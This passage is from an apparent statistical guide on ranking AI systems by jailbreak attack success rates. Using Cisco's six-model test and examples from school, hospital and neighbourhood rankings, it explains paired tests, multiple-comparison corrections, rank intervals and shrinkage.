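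In *Decoupling Visualization and Testing when Presenting Confidence Intervals*, Armstrong and Poirier (2025) first run a proper test on every pair, then search for a confidence level at which overlap reproduces as many of the results as possible. In a political experiment with 30 comparisons of interest, overlap between 95% intervals gave the wrong answer for seven, while any level between 81.7% and 86.3% gave the right answer for all 30. When no single level fits every pair, the chart needs a note listing the exceptions.

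The shorter bars are also misleading when read one at a time. If a buyer checks whether a single system's bar excludes a fixed limit, such as 10%, the error rate is no longer 5%. *Ranking and mapping of universities and research-focused institutions worldwide* (2012) gives it as 16.3%. Wright and colleagues suggest drawing both intervals on one bar, with small marks where the shorter one ends.

Each comparison also has to be between a single pair of systems that the reader had a reason to compare. Someone who searches a chart for the widest gap is in effect making many comparisons, and those need a further correction.

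### Schools that could not be separated

Goldstein and Spiegelhalter applied these intervals to English schools, starting with published results for A-levels, the exams pupils usually take at 18, at the non-selective state schools in one local authority. The schools had 8 to 81 students a year and averaged 44, close to the 50 prompts per system in Cisco's test. When results were averaged over two years, one school could be distinguished from each of the six highest schools, and another from each of the four highest. The intervals separated no other pair. No two schools differed significantly in how much their results had changed from one year to the next.

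Goldstein and Spiegelhalter then analysed a larger set of results from 325 schools and colleges with 21,654 students. Some schools admit stronger students than others, so they adjusted for results in the GCSE exams, usually taken at 16. They drew intervals for a random sample of 75 institutions and estimated that about two thirds of all pairs could not be separated. They concluded that such a ranking can help identify a few extreme schools for further study but can't support a definitive judgement on any one school.

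The adjustment changed the schools' order considerably. The correlation between their raw averages and adjusted results was only 0.59, so some schools with high raw averages did poorly after adjustment, and some with low raw averages did well.

Goldstein and Spiegelhalter also object to judging each school by whether its interval includes the overall average. Parents usually choose between two or three local schools, and the average has no special importance to them. Two schools can both have intervals that include the average and still differ significantly from each other. Similarly, labelling two AI systems "not significantly different from average" doesn't help someone choose between them.

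### Shared prompts call for a paired test

Fisher's test and Newcombe's interval assume that the two samples are independent. That assumption fails when both systems face the same prompts, because a prompt that works on one system is often more likely to work on the other. The standard error of the difference is then

√(s₁² + s₂² − 2r × s₁ × s₂)

where r is the correlation between the two rates. A positive correlation makes the standard error smaller, so the overlap rule becomes even stricter. If the standard errors are equal and r is 0.5, even the 84% bars are too long. They separate by chance only about 0.6% of the time, not 5%.

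McNemar's exact test compares two systems tested on the same prompts. It ignores the prompts on which the attack succeeded against both systems or failed against both, since those don't show which system is safer. On the remaining prompts, called discordant, the attack succeeded against only one system. If the systems have the same true attack success rate, that system is equally likely to be either of the two. The p-value is the probability, under this assumption, of a split at least as uneven as the observed one.

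Suppose a tester runs the same 100 prompts on two systems, and 30 succeed against System A and 20 against System B. If 12 prompts succeed only against A and two only against B, 14 prompts are discordant. The probability of two or fewer heads in 14 tosses of a fair coin is (1 + 14 + 91)/16,384, or 0.65%. Doubling it to allow for an equally uneven split in the other direction gives a p-value of 0.013. If 25 prompts succeed only against A and 15 only against B, the totals are still 30 and 20, but the p-value is 0.15.

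| Worked on both | Only on A | Only on B | On neither | McNemar's exact p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 0 | 70 | 0.002 |
| 18 | 12 | 2 | 68 | 0.013 |
| 5 | 25 | 15 | 55 | 0.15 |
| 0 | 30 | 20 | 50 | 0.20 |

Every row has the same attack success rates, 30% and 20%, so a reader who has only those rates can't tell how strong the evidence for a difference is. Fisher's test on the totals gives a p-value of about 0.14, close to the third row, because it treats the two systems' results as independent, and two systems with unrelated weaknesses would share about six successful prompts (30% of 20). To allow a paired test, the tester has to publish the result for every prompt on every system. A table of ones and zeros with one row per prompt is enough.

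The same table gives an interval for the difference. Bowyer and colleagues describe the standard calculation, which treats each prompt's difference as a single score. Here the score is 1 if the attack worked only on A, −1 if only on B, and 0 otherwise. With b and c as the two discordant counts and n as the number of prompts, the standard error of the average score is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n

For counts of 12 and 2, the standard error is √13/100, or 3.6 points, and the 95% interval for the difference is 3 to 17 points. For counts of 25 and 15, the standard error is 6.2 points and the interval is −2 to 22 points. These intervals also rely on a normal approximation, so the exact p-value is more reliable when there are few discordant prompts.

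Cisco published no prompt-level results, so the Fisher tests in this section treat the systems' samples as independent. If every system faced the same 50 prompts, the totals still limit the range of p-values that McNemar's test could give. The p-value is lowest when every prompt that worked on the system with the lower rate also worked on the other, and highest when as few prompts as possible worked on both. The table gives both values for each pair of neighbours in the ranking.

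| Pair | Gap in points | Newcombe's 95% interval | Fisher's p-value | Possible range of McNemar's p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10 | −8 to 27 | 0.39 | 0.06 to 0.47 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro | 28 | 8 to 45 | 0.009 | 0.0001 to 0.06 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o | 22 | 5 to 38 | 0.02 | 0.001 to 0.04 |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B | 10 | −2 to 23 | 0.16 | 0.06 to 0.18 |
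| Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek R1 | 4 | −4 to 13 | 0.49 | 0.50 |

The difference between Gemini and GPT-4o would be significant at the 5% level regardless of which prompts succeeded against each system. The differences between o1-preview and Claude, and between GPT-4o and Llama, could not be significant, because the totals in each pair are only five prompts apart. The test uses the discordant prompts, which succeeded against one system but not the other. Even if these split 5 to 0, the p-value is 0.0625, and at least six are needed to get below 0.05.

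Both exact tests tend to be cautious because counts are whole numbers, which usually keeps the false positive rate below 5%. A common variant, the mid-p test, counts only half the probability of the observed result. It would reduce the p-value for GPT-4o and Gemini from 0.020 to 0.012 in Fisher's test, and the p-value for a 5-to-0 split from 0.06 to 0.03 in McNemar's. The second change crosses the 5% threshold, so the tester should also decide in advance whether to use mid-p.

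Related prompts also distort McNemar's test. If 10 of the 12 prompts that worked only on A share a template, the p-value of 0.013 is too low.

### A non-significant difference does not show equality

A p-value above 0.05 may mean that two systems are about equally safe, or that the test was too small to detect a difference. *A "Significant" Shift in Statistical Interpretation in Ecology and Evolution* lists confusing these two cases as a common error, whether the reader relies on overlapping intervals or on an interval that includes zero.

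Small samples can fail to show a difference between two rates without showing that the rates are equal. Goldstein (2013), in *Educational league tables and spurious comparisons*, criticised official tables that showed 17% of low-attaining pupils at one London school gaining good exam results, compared with 9% at another. These were 4 of 24 pupils and 3 of 32, so one pupil fewer at the first school and one more at the second would have made the rates equal. He was right that the gap is no evidence of a difference, and Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.45. But he also wrote that there was "no real difference", which data on 56 pupils can't establish. Newcombe's interval for the difference runs from −11 to 27 percentage points, so either school could have been considerably better.

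An equivalence test can support a claim that two systems are similar. The tester first sets a margin, the largest difference in true rates that would not matter in practice. Two one-sided tests, each with a 5% risk of error, must then rule out a difference larger than the margin in either direction. This amounts to checking whether the 90% interval for the difference, which leaves out 5% on each side, lies entirely within the margin.

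Newcombe's 90% interval for the difference between o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is −5 to 25 points. With a margin of 10 points, the test shows neither a difference nor equivalence, so 50 prompts are too few to settle the question. The 90% interval for Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek R1 is −2 to 11 points, which makes them equivalent with a margin of 15 points but not with a margin of 10. A tester could get either result by choosing the margin after seeing the interval.

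Small tests can rarely show that two systems are equivalent within a useful margin. If each system were tested on a different set of 50 prompts and attacks succeeded on 15 in each set, the observed difference would be zero, but the 90% interval would extend about 15 points either way. Testing both systems on the same prompts can narrow the interval. If the systems disagreed on only four of 50 shared prompts, two in each direction, the standard error would be 4 points and the 90% interval would extend roughly 7 points either way. That would be narrow enough to show equivalence within a margin of 10 points, although the normal approximation is rough with only four disagreements.

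With a large enough sample, a difference can also be statistically significant but too small to matter. If two systems had attack success rates of 30% and 32% on 10,000 separate prompts each, the p-value would be about 0.002, but the 90% interval for the difference would be about 1 to 3 points, well within a margin of 5 points.

A developer replacing an old system with a cheaper one may need to show only that the new one's true attack success rate is not higher by more than the margin. Medical researchers call this a non-inferiority test and use it to compare new treatments with established ones. The choice of interval can also affect the result of this test. *Confidence interval of risk difference by different statistical methods* re-analysed antibiotic trials and found non-inferiority in 170 of 216 comparisons with the normal interval but in 165 with Newcombe's.

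## Comparing all systems at once and putting intervals on their ranks

Ranking k systems involves k(k − 1)/2 pairs, or 15 for six systems and 45 for ten. Each test of two equally safe systems at the 5% level has a 5% chance of finding a false difference, so the chance of at least one false difference grows with the number of systems. The figures in the table are calculated with the normal approximation for systems that have the same true attack success rate, each tested on a separate set of prompts. The last column gives the stricter threshold under the Bonferroni correction.

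| Systems | Pairs | Chance of at least one false difference | Bonferroni threshold for each pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 5% | 0.05 |
| 6 | 15 | 37% | 0.0033 |
| 10 | 45 | 63% | 0.0011 |
| 20 | 190 | 92% | 0.00026 |

Comparing six systems in pairs takes 15 tests. If the tests were independent and each had a 5% chance of finding a false difference, the chance of at least one false difference would be 1 − 0.95^15, or 54%. The real chance is lower because the pairs share systems, so false differences tend to occur together. For example, a system that draws unlucky prompts will look worse than several others at once.

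### Two ways to limit false claims

The family-wise error rate is the chance of reporting at least one false difference across all the comparisons. The false discovery rate is the expected share of reported differences that are false. A tester who reports 20 differences with a false discovery rate of 5% can expect about one of them to be false.

Published rankings need control of the family-wise error rate because one false statement that a product is less safe than its rival can drive away the developer's customers, and readers can't tell which statement is false. Rank intervals need the same control because declaring a single difference that doesn't exist can produce an interval that misses the system's true rank.

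Controlling the false discovery rate works well when the goal is to find results worth retesting. If a developer compares 20 versions of a system and plans to retest every apparent improvement on new prompts, a few false positives only add a little retesting, while a strict correction would miss some of the real improvements.

### Bonferroni, Holm and Tukey

The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable family-wise error rate, the chance of making at least one false claim, by the number of comparisons. For 15 pairs, the threshold for each is 0.05/15, or about 0.0033. The family-wise error rate can't exceed the sum of the 15 separate chances of a false claim, which is at most 0.05. This holds however the results are related, so the correction also works when all the systems are tested on the same prompts.

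The table gives Fisher's p-value for every pair in Cisco's 2025 test, again treating the samples as independent.

| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 0.39 | 0.0003 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | | 0.0090 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | | | 0.020 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 |
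| GPT-4o | | | | 0.16 | 0.012 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | | | | | 0.49 |

Twelve of the 15 pairs differ significantly at the 5% level without a correction, and nine do with the Bonferroni threshold. The three that are no longer significant are Claude vs. Gemini, GPT-4o vs. R1, and Gemini vs. GPT-4o.

Holm's method also controls the family-wise error rate, and it never finds fewer differences than Bonferroni. The tester proceeds as follows:

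1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05/15, the second smallest with 0.05/14, the third with 0.05/13, and so on.
3. Claim a difference each time the p-value is at or below its threshold.
4. Stop at the first p-value above its threshold, and make no claim for that pair or any later one.

The threshold can rise because each correct claim leaves fewer pairs on which a false claim is still possible. In Cisco's test, the nine smallest p-values are well below their thresholds. The tenth, 0.0090 for Claude and Gemini, is just above its threshold of 0.05/6, or 0.0083, so Holm separates the same nine pairs as Bonferroni. One more successful attack on Gemini would have lowered the p-value to about 0.005 and separated the pair.

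The Benjamini–Hochberg method controls the false discovery rate. It compares the k-th smallest p-value with a threshold of 0.05 × k/15, finds the largest k whose p-value is at or below its threshold, and counts the k pairs with the smallest p-values as different. The twelfth p-value, 0.020, is below its threshold of 0.04, and the thirteenth, 0.16, is above its threshold of 0.043, so the method gives 12 differences. The standard proof of its error rate doesn't cover comparisons that share systems, so the 5% limit on the false discovery rate is only approximate here.

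Tukey's method, designed for comparing averages, divides the gap between each pair of systems by its standard error. If six systems have equal true rates and equal standard errors, the largest of the 15 ratios exceeds 2.85 in 5% of samples. The tester therefore claims a difference for any pair with a ratio above 2.85. The Bonferroni cut-off is 2.94, so Tukey's method can detect slightly smaller gaps.

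The gap between Claude and Gemini is 28 points, 2.92 times its standard error of 9.6. Tukey's method separates this pair, while Bonferroni and Holm don't. But Tukey's method relies on the normal approximation, which is poor near 0% and 100%. It also separates GPT-4o from R1 by a tiny margin, but only because the normal formula gives R1 a standard error of zero. Fisher's test with Holm's thresholds is safer for small attack tests. If the systems were tested on the same prompts and the tester has the results for each prompt, McNemar's test should replace Fisher's, with the same thresholds.

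With McNemar's test, the stricter threshold also sets a minimum gap. Even if every discordant prompt favours the same system, a tester needs at least ten of them to get below 0.0033, because nine give a p-value of 0.0039. Every attack on R1 succeeded, so R1 and GPT-4o differ on only seven prompts, and the test could not have separated them under Bonferroni even with prompt-level data.

### From tests to rank intervals

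Counting the results of pairwise tests can give each system a rank interval, where rank 1 is the lowest true attack success rate.

lower end = 1 + number of systems shown to be safer

upper end = total number of systems − number of systems shown to be less safe

For example, the Bonferroni tests show that o1-preview is safer than Gemini and that Llama and R1 are less safe. At least one system ranks ahead of Gemini and at least two rank behind it, so its rank is between 2 and 4. When all the claims are true, which happens in at least 95% of repeated tests, every system's interval contains its true rank.

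| System | Successes out of 50 | Shown to be safer | Shown to be less safe | 95% rank interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 13 | 0 | 4 | 1–2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18 | 0 | 3 | 1–3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 32 | 1 | 2 | 2–4 |
| GPT-4o | 43 | 2 | 0 | 3–6 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 48 | 3 | 0 | 4–6 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 50 | 3 | 0 | 4–6 |

DeepSeek R1 was the only system on which every attack succeeded, but these intervals don't show that it was the worst. Its true rank could be anywhere from 4 to 6, the same range as Llama's. The data do firmly separate o1-preview and Claude from the three systems with the highest rates.

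Al Mohamad, Goeman and van Zwet (2018), in *Simultaneous Confidence Intervals for Ranks With Application to Ranking Institutions*, use Tukey's method for the tests and then count in the same way. They also propose a summary called rankability, which runs from 0, when the data separate no pair, to 1, when they separate every pair. With n systems it is

rankability = 1 − (sum of the interval widths) / (n(n − 1))

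An interval's width is its upper end minus its lower end. The six systems' widths add up to 12, so the rankability is 1 − 12/30, or 0.60. This equals the share of pairs that the tests separated, nine out of 15, because each unseparated pair widens both systems' intervals by one rank.

Widening the six intervals for the rates until all of them are jointly reliable, then counting the pairs that don't overlap, can miss differences that a direct test detects. Bazylik, Mogstad and colleagues (2024) call this method "excessively crude" in *Finite- and Large-Sample Inference for Ranks using Multinomial Data*, for the same reason that overlap is a poor test for a single pair. With six systems, each interval needs a confidence level of 1 − 0.05/6, or 99.2%. At that level, o1-preview's Clopper–Pearson interval ends just above 45% and Gemini's starts just below it, so the method doesn't separate them,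 although Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.0003.

### The rank of one system

A developer may care only about the rank of its own product. *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighborhoods* (Mogstad, Romano and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes an interval for one system's rank from a set of intervals for all ranks. The interval for one system needs only the comparisons that involve it, here five instead of 15, so the Bonferroni threshold rises from 0.0033 to 0.01 (0.05/5).

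| System | No correction | This system only, 5 comparisons | All systems together, 15 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 1–2 | 1–2 | 1–2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1–2 | 1–2 | 1–3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3 | 3–4 | 2–4 |
| GPT-4o | 4–5 | 3–6 | 3–6 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4–6 | 4–6 | 4–6 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5–6 | 4–6 | 4–6 |

The p-value of 0.0090 for Claude and Gemini now falls below the threshold, which narrows both systems' intervals. But each interval in the middle column has 95% coverage only when taken alone, and only if the reader chose that system before seeing the results. Publishing the whole column gives no such guarantee that all six intervals are right together. Al Mohamad, Goeman and van Zwet criticise earlier hospital rankings for this mistake, because the analysts corrected for each hospital's own comparisons but not for the number of hospitals.

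Mogstad and colleagues illustrate the interval for one rank with five American commuting zones (groups of counties), ranked by a measure of children's chances of moving up the income scale. Higher is better here, so rank 1 is the highest value. Trenton's estimate is 0.433. Only Linton (0.608), which is higher, and Albany (0.331), which is lower, can be separated from Trenton, so the interval for Trenton's rank is 2 to 4. Gordon (0.443) is too close to separate. Jordan (0.413) is twice as far away, but its standard error is five times Trenton's, so it can't be separated either.

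### Errors of direction

A rank interval depends on which system in each pair is safer. A test might correctly find that two systems differ but identify the wrong one as safer, which statisticians call a directional error. Mogstad and colleagues show that a rank interval is reliable only if the tests control directional errors as well as findings of a difference where none exists.

Bonferroni controls both, because a two-sided test with a threshold of 0.0033 is equivalent to two one-sided tests, each with half that threshold, and the risks still add up to at most 5%. Holm's method is less straightforward, because its thresholds rise after each claim. Mogstad and colleagues warn that a stepwise method may fail to control directional errors if it removes both directions of a comparison as soon as the data support one of them.

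They solve this by treating "A is less safe than B" and "B is less safe than A" as separate hypotheses. Six systems then have 30 one-sided hypotheses, and each claim removes only one. Bazylik and colleagues apply Holm's method to such a list. In Cisco's test, after nine claims, the next threshold is 0.05/21, or 0.0024. The one-sided p-value for Claude and Gemini is higher, at 0.0045, so the method stops there and the rank intervals don't change.

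The choice between five two-sided tests and ten one-sided hypotheses matters for Gemini's rank on its own. Ordinary Holm with five two-sided tests separates Gemini from all its rivals, since the last p-value, 0.020 for GPT-4o, only has to be below 0.05. Gemini's rank would then be exactly 3. With ten one-sided hypotheses, the GPT-4o comparison has a p-value of 0.0099, above its threshold of 0.05/6, or 0.0083, so Gemini's interval is 3–4. A tester who wants a guarantee on the rank should report that interval.

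Al Mohamad, Goeman and van Zwet raise the same concern about stepwise versions of Tukey's method. These control false differences, but nobody has proved that they control errors of direction, so the three researchers use only the one-step version.

### Which systems could be the safest

A buyer may want to know only which systems could be the safest. With six systems, comparing the one with the lowest observed rate with each of the others takes five tests. Because the tester picks that system after seeing the data, the five gaps always include the widest of the 15 gaps between pairs. If all six systems had the same true rate, five tests with a threshold of 0.01 would therefore produce a false difference about 10% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. Dunnett's method, which compares several treatments with one control, has the same problem here because it assumes that the tester chose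 the control in advance.

A better approach is to rule out a system if any of the five others has a lower attack success rate with a one-sided p-value of 0.01 or less. The truly safest system has at most a 1% chance of falsely losing to each of the five, so it stays in the set of possible safest systems in at least 95% of tests.

In Cisco's test, the set of possible safest systems consists of o1-preview and Claude. Claude is included because its one-sided p-value against o1-preview is about 0.19. Gemini is excluded because its p-value is 0.0001, and so are the three systems with higher attack success rates than Gemini.

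The same procedure in reverse finds the systems that could be the least safe. These are Llama and R1; GPT-4o drops out because its one-sided p-value against R1 is 0.006. GPT-4o's rank interval of 3–6 still includes last place because it comes from stricter tests that cover all six ranks. A tester who reports both the systems that could be safest and those that could be least safe takes a 5% risk of error on each set.

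Gupta developed a method of this kind in 1956 for normally distributed averages with equal, known variances. It keeps every candidate whose average is within a fixed distance of the apparent best. Mogstad and colleagues point out that Gupta's guarantee covers one best candidate, so if two tie for first, his set may contain only one of them. Their method covers all tied candidates, allows unequal variances and extends to the top two, top three or any other number.

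### Why ranking resampled data misleads near ties

The bootstrap seems to be an easier way to get a rank interval. The tester resamples each system's results, ranks the systems on the resampled data, repeats this thousands of times and takes the middle 95% of each system's ranks. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter proposed a version for league tables, and the OECD uses one to report a "range of ranks" for countries in its PISA tests of 15-year-olds.

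The method fails when true rates are close together. In the earlier example of ten systems with a true rate of 20%, chance alone typically spread the observed rates from about 12% to 29%. The bootstrap resamples as if those observed rates were the true ones, which adds a second round of random variation. A system observed at 29% will almost never come first in the resampled data, so its interval will exclude rank 1, even though all ten systems are equally safe.

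Mogstad and colleagues prove this for systems with equal true values. They consider a one-sided interval that includes rank 1 if the system comes first in at least 5% of resamples. With two systems, the interval has exactly 95% coverage. With more than two, the system has to beat the luckiest of its rivals to come first, and that rival tends to be luckier when there are more of them. Coverage therefore falls towards zero as the number of systems grows. Their proof implies coverage below 77% for ten identical systems.

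The bootstrap would also make R1's last place look certain. R1's resamples never contain a failed attack, so it would finish last, or tied for last, in every one. The pairwise tests, however, leave its rank anywhere from 4 to 6.

Al Mohamad, Goeman and van Zwet measured the coverage of a Monte Carlo method that extends the idea to all ranks at once. They drew true values from a normal distribution, added errors with a standard deviation of 1, and checked how often all the intervals contained the true ranks, with a target of 90%.

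| Systems | Spread of true values, in standard errors | Coverage of the Monte Carlo method | Coverage of the Tukey-based method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 46.8% | 99.8% |
| 10 | 2 | 81.4% | 99.7% |
| 50 | 0.5 | 0.0% | 99.7% |
| 50 | 2 | 6.5% | 100.0% |

For an attack test with 50 prompts per system and true rates near 30%, a spread of 0.5 standard errors is about three percentage points. The Monte Carlo intervals are shorter than the Tukey-based ones but often miss the true ranks. With ten systems and a spread of 2 standard errors, their average width is 53% of the maximum possible, compared with 81% for the Tukey-based intervals.

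The Tukey-based intervals are wider than necessary if no two systems have exactly the same true value. Al Mohamad, Goeman and van Zwet therefore suggest a less strict threshold for rankings without exact ties. With ten systems and equal standard errors, running Tukey's method at a significance level of 0.158 still gives 95% coverage for the ranks. In the simulation with ten systems and a spread of 2, a similar adjustment reduced the average width from 81% to 73%. Assuming no exact ties is reasonable for different AI systems, because their true rates would rarely be identical, but the assumption fails if the same underlying model is listed under two names.

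The rank intervals for surgeons and fertility clinics described earlier also came from ranking simulated values, so they may be too narrow. This is a further reason not to read much into individual places in those tables. Bayesian rank intervals can also be too narrow near ties.

The bootstrap still gives the right coverage in large samples, even when systems tie, if it is used as Mogstad and colleagues use it. They use it to estimate how large the biggest error among all the differences between systems is likely to be. They then make the intervals for the differences wide enough to allow for that error, and count the intervals that exclude zero.

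### Exact methods for small counts

Large-sample guarantees offer little comfort with 50 prompts and two or three successes. Bazylik and colleagues developed an exact method for a related kind of data, surveys in which each person picks one political party. To compare two parties, they look only at the people who chose one of the two. If the parties have equal support, each of those people is equally likely to have chosen either, so the calculation is the same as for tosses of a fair coin. If j is the party with x supporters and the two parties have s supporters together, the one-sided p-value is

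p = (1/2^s) × Σ C(s, i), summed from i = x to s

Here C(s, i) is the number of ways to choose i people out of s. Holm's method then corrects for the many comparisons, and counting gives the rank intervals. Attack tests differ because a prompt can succeed against several systems, so they use Fisher's or McNemar's test instead. The remaining steps are the same.

Bazylik and colleagues applied the method to 234 survey respondents in Greater Melbourne. The Greens had 9% support and ranked fourth of seven categories. The exact 95% interval for their rank contained only rank 4, while the two bootstrap methods that allow for ties each gave an interval of 3 to 7. For the two smallest categories, one of these bootstrap methods gave intervals covering the entire ranking.

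That version divides each difference by its standard error in the resample. The two smallest categories had only one and two supporters, so about 5% of resamples would include none of the three. The standard error is then zero and the ratio is infinite. If this happens in enough resamples, the threshold for a significant difference is also infinite, so no difference counts as significant. Bazylik and colleagues avoided the problem by merging the smallest categories or lowering the confidence level to 90%. The safest systems in an attack test may also have only one or two successful attacks against them, but merging these systems would make it impossible to rank them against each other.

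In simulations based on the Melbourne data, the exact intervals always had at least 95% coverage. Intervals from ranking resampled data had coverage as low as 59.5% for one of the seven categories. Holm's intervals were hardly shorter than Bonferroni's, so a tester without suitable software loses little by using Bonferroni.

In another simulation with only three categories, the bootstrap intervals for the differences sometimes had coverage below 40%, but the rank intervals made from them still had coverage of at least 95%. A rank depends only on which of two values is larger, so an interval can miss the exact difference and still give the correct rank. The simulations don't all favour exact methods, since in some settings the bootstrap intervals that allow for ties were slightly shorter and still reliable.

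Al Mohamad, van Zwet and colleagues (2017), in *Simultaneous confidence sets for ranks using the partitioning principle*, test every possible order of the institutions, including ties, instead of testing pairs. Only one order can be true, so each can be tested at the 5% level without a correction, and the orders that aren't rejected show which ranks remain possible. In their simulations, this sometimes worked better than Tukey's method when true values were close or the data were noisy. But the number of orders grows quickly, from 13 for three systems to 4,683 for six, and the tests assume normally distributed estimates.

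### When rankings stay informative

Rank intervals are narrow when the differences between true values are large compared with the standard errors. The 2018 PISA reading results, for which each country tested at least 5,000 students, meet this condition at the top and bottom of the table. Mogstad and colleagues calculated rank intervals for the 36 OECD countries with reading scores, so that all the intervals would contain the true ranks at once in 95% of samples.

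| Country | Reading score | Observed rank | 95% rank interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 523 | 1 | 1–6 |
| Canada | 520 | 2 | 1–7 |
| Korea | 514 | 5 | 1–12 |
| Greece | 457 | 33 | 29–34 |
| Mexico | 420 | 35 | 35–36 |
| Colombia | 412 | 36 | 35–36 |

Only seven countries could be among the top three, and only five among the bottom three. Mexico and Colombia are far below the rest, so their rank intervals are very short even though their order is uncertain. Korea is only nine points behind Estonia, but many countries have scores close to Korea's, so its interval covers a third of the table.

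Mogstad and colleagues then re-analysed rankings of American neighbourhoods by the average income rank that children from poorer families reach as adults. The ranking of the 50 most populous commuting zones remained informative. The interval for San Francisco's rank ran from 1 to 4, and Charlotte's from 48 to 50.

Ranking the same 50 places using estimates from families that had moved gave a very different result. These estimates are meant to separate the effect of the place from the kind of family that lives there, but they are so much less precise that they gave almost no information about ranks. Seattle had the highest estimate, and its rank interval was 1 to 44. None of the 50 places could be ruled out of the top five.

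Finer divisions also made the ranking less informative. Among all 741 commuting zones, the data rarely showed whether a place belonged in the top or bottom half, except in parts of the Southeast and the Great Plains. The Seattle area's 397 census tracts form 78,606 pairs, of which at most 30.2% differed significantly even before any correction. After correction, the tract with the lowest estimate could have been among the best four. Mogstad and colleagues conclude that in such cases researchers may be "demanding too much from the data".

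The outcome chosen for a ranking can matter as much as the sample size. Al Mohamad, Goeman and van Zwet compared 61 Dutch hospitals, each with at least 54 patients who had surgery for an abdominal aneurysm. The hospitals were practically indistinguishable when ranked by deaths within 30 days, with a rankability of 0.001. Their rankability was 0.24 when they were ranked by type of surgery, and only seven could have been first.

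The three researchers attribute the first result to a lack of real differences in mortality, citing a p-value of 0.95 from a test for variation between hospitals. A high p-value does not prove that the hospitals have equal mortality, especially when deaths are rare. An attack test in which nearly every system refuses nearly every prompt would have the same problem. Its rank intervals would be wide, and adding more similar prompts might narrow them only slowly.

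### Whether corrected intervals are too wide to guide a choice

A buyer who has to choose one system may not find it helpful to learn that GPT-4o ranks somewhere from third to sixth. The corrections also reduce the number of separated pairs in Cisco's test from 12 to nine, and some of the three lost differences are probably real.

A buyer often doesn't need the full ranking. The set of possible safest systems contains only o1-preview and Claude, so a buyer who cares most about these attacks can drop the other four and choose between those two on price or quality. A buyer who had narrowed the choice to Claude and Gemini before seeing the results needs only one test, at the usual threshold of 0.05, and the p-value of 0.0090 supports Claude. Because this buyer chose the pair in advance, the number of other pairs in the table doesn't affect their risk of error.

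Even when rank intervals are wide, a ranking can still give useful information about groups. Among the 50 most populous commuting zones, Mogstad and colleagues found that only those with observed ranks of 20 or better could belong in the top third, and only those ranked 31 or worse could belong in the bottom third. A policy that favours the observed top third over the observed bottom third would therefore be unlikely to favour a zone that truly belongs in the bottom third.

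An experiment in Seattle offered low-income families help moving to tracts with estimates in roughly the top third, but the rank intervals couldn't confirm that any particular tract belonged there. Mogstad and colleagues also compared the average of the selected third with the average of the rest, using methods that account for the selection. One method put the difference between 3.4 and 9.1 percentile points in children's later income rank, which suggests that the selected group was better on average. A stricter method, which concerns the specific tracts selected, gave −3.0 to 9.1, so it left open whether those tracts were better on average.

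If a buyer has no other basis for choosing, the system with the lowest observed rate is a sensible pick when every system faced the same number of prompts. A rank interval of 1–2 for o1-preview is a reason not to pay much more for it on the strength of this test alone, but it isn't a reason to choose Claude instead. How much a wrong choice would matter depends on the gap in true rates, which the ranks don't show. Newcombe's interval for the gap between o1-preview and Claude runs from −8 to 27 points, so the choice could matter a great deal or hardly at all.

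## Pulling extreme rates towards the average

When systems are tested on different numbers of prompts, one tested on only a few often has the lowest observed rate by luck. Shrinkage accounts for this by moving each estimate towards the group average, and it moves estimates based on few prompts the furthest.

### The multilevel model

A multilevel model treats each system's true rate as a draw from a group distribution, which describes how true rates vary between systems. It treats the number of successful attacks on each system as a binomial draw at that system's true rate.

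A beta distribution makes the arithmetic easy. If the group distribution is Beta(a, b), its mean is a/(a + b), and a system with S successes on n prompts has the posterior distribution

Beta(a + S, b + n − S)

The Bayesian interval for one system uses the same formula, but here the tester learns a and b from the whole group instead of starting from a flat prior. The posterior mean is a weighted average of the system's own rate and the group mean:

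(a + S)/(a + b + n) = w × S/n + (1 − w) × a/(a + b), where w = n/(n + a + b)

This has the same effect as giving every system a + b extra prompts with average results. Suppose the group distribution is Beta(3, 17), which has a mean of 15% and a standard deviation of 7.8 percentage points. Each system then gets 20 extra prompts, three of which are successful attacks.

| System | Successes | Observed rate | Weight on own rate | Shrunken estimate |
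|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 of 20 | 5% | 0.50 | 10.0% |
| B | 8 of 100 | 8% | 0.83 | 9.2% |

A has the lower observed rate, but B has the lower shrunken estimate. The evidence for the new order is very weak, since B has only a 53% posterior probability of being safer.

Shrinkage reduces the average error over many systems. If Beta(3, 17) is the right group distribution, the typical (root-mean-square) error with 20 prompts falls from 7.8 percentage points for the observed rate to 5.5 for the shrunken rate. With 100 prompts, it falls only from 3.5 to 3.2.

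AI researchers already use such models, though mostly for parts of a benchmark. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) applies a Beta-binomial model to accuracy on several tasks, which reduces the noise from tasks with few questions. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) describes similar work on task types and on subgroups in fairness studies.

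### Estimating the group distribution

The tester has to estimate a and b from the results. A simple method starts from the variance of the observed rates and subtracts the part that sampling error explains:

variance between systems = variance of observed rates − average sampling variance

If m is the average rate, then a + b = m(1 − m)/(variance between systems) − 1, and a = m(a + b).

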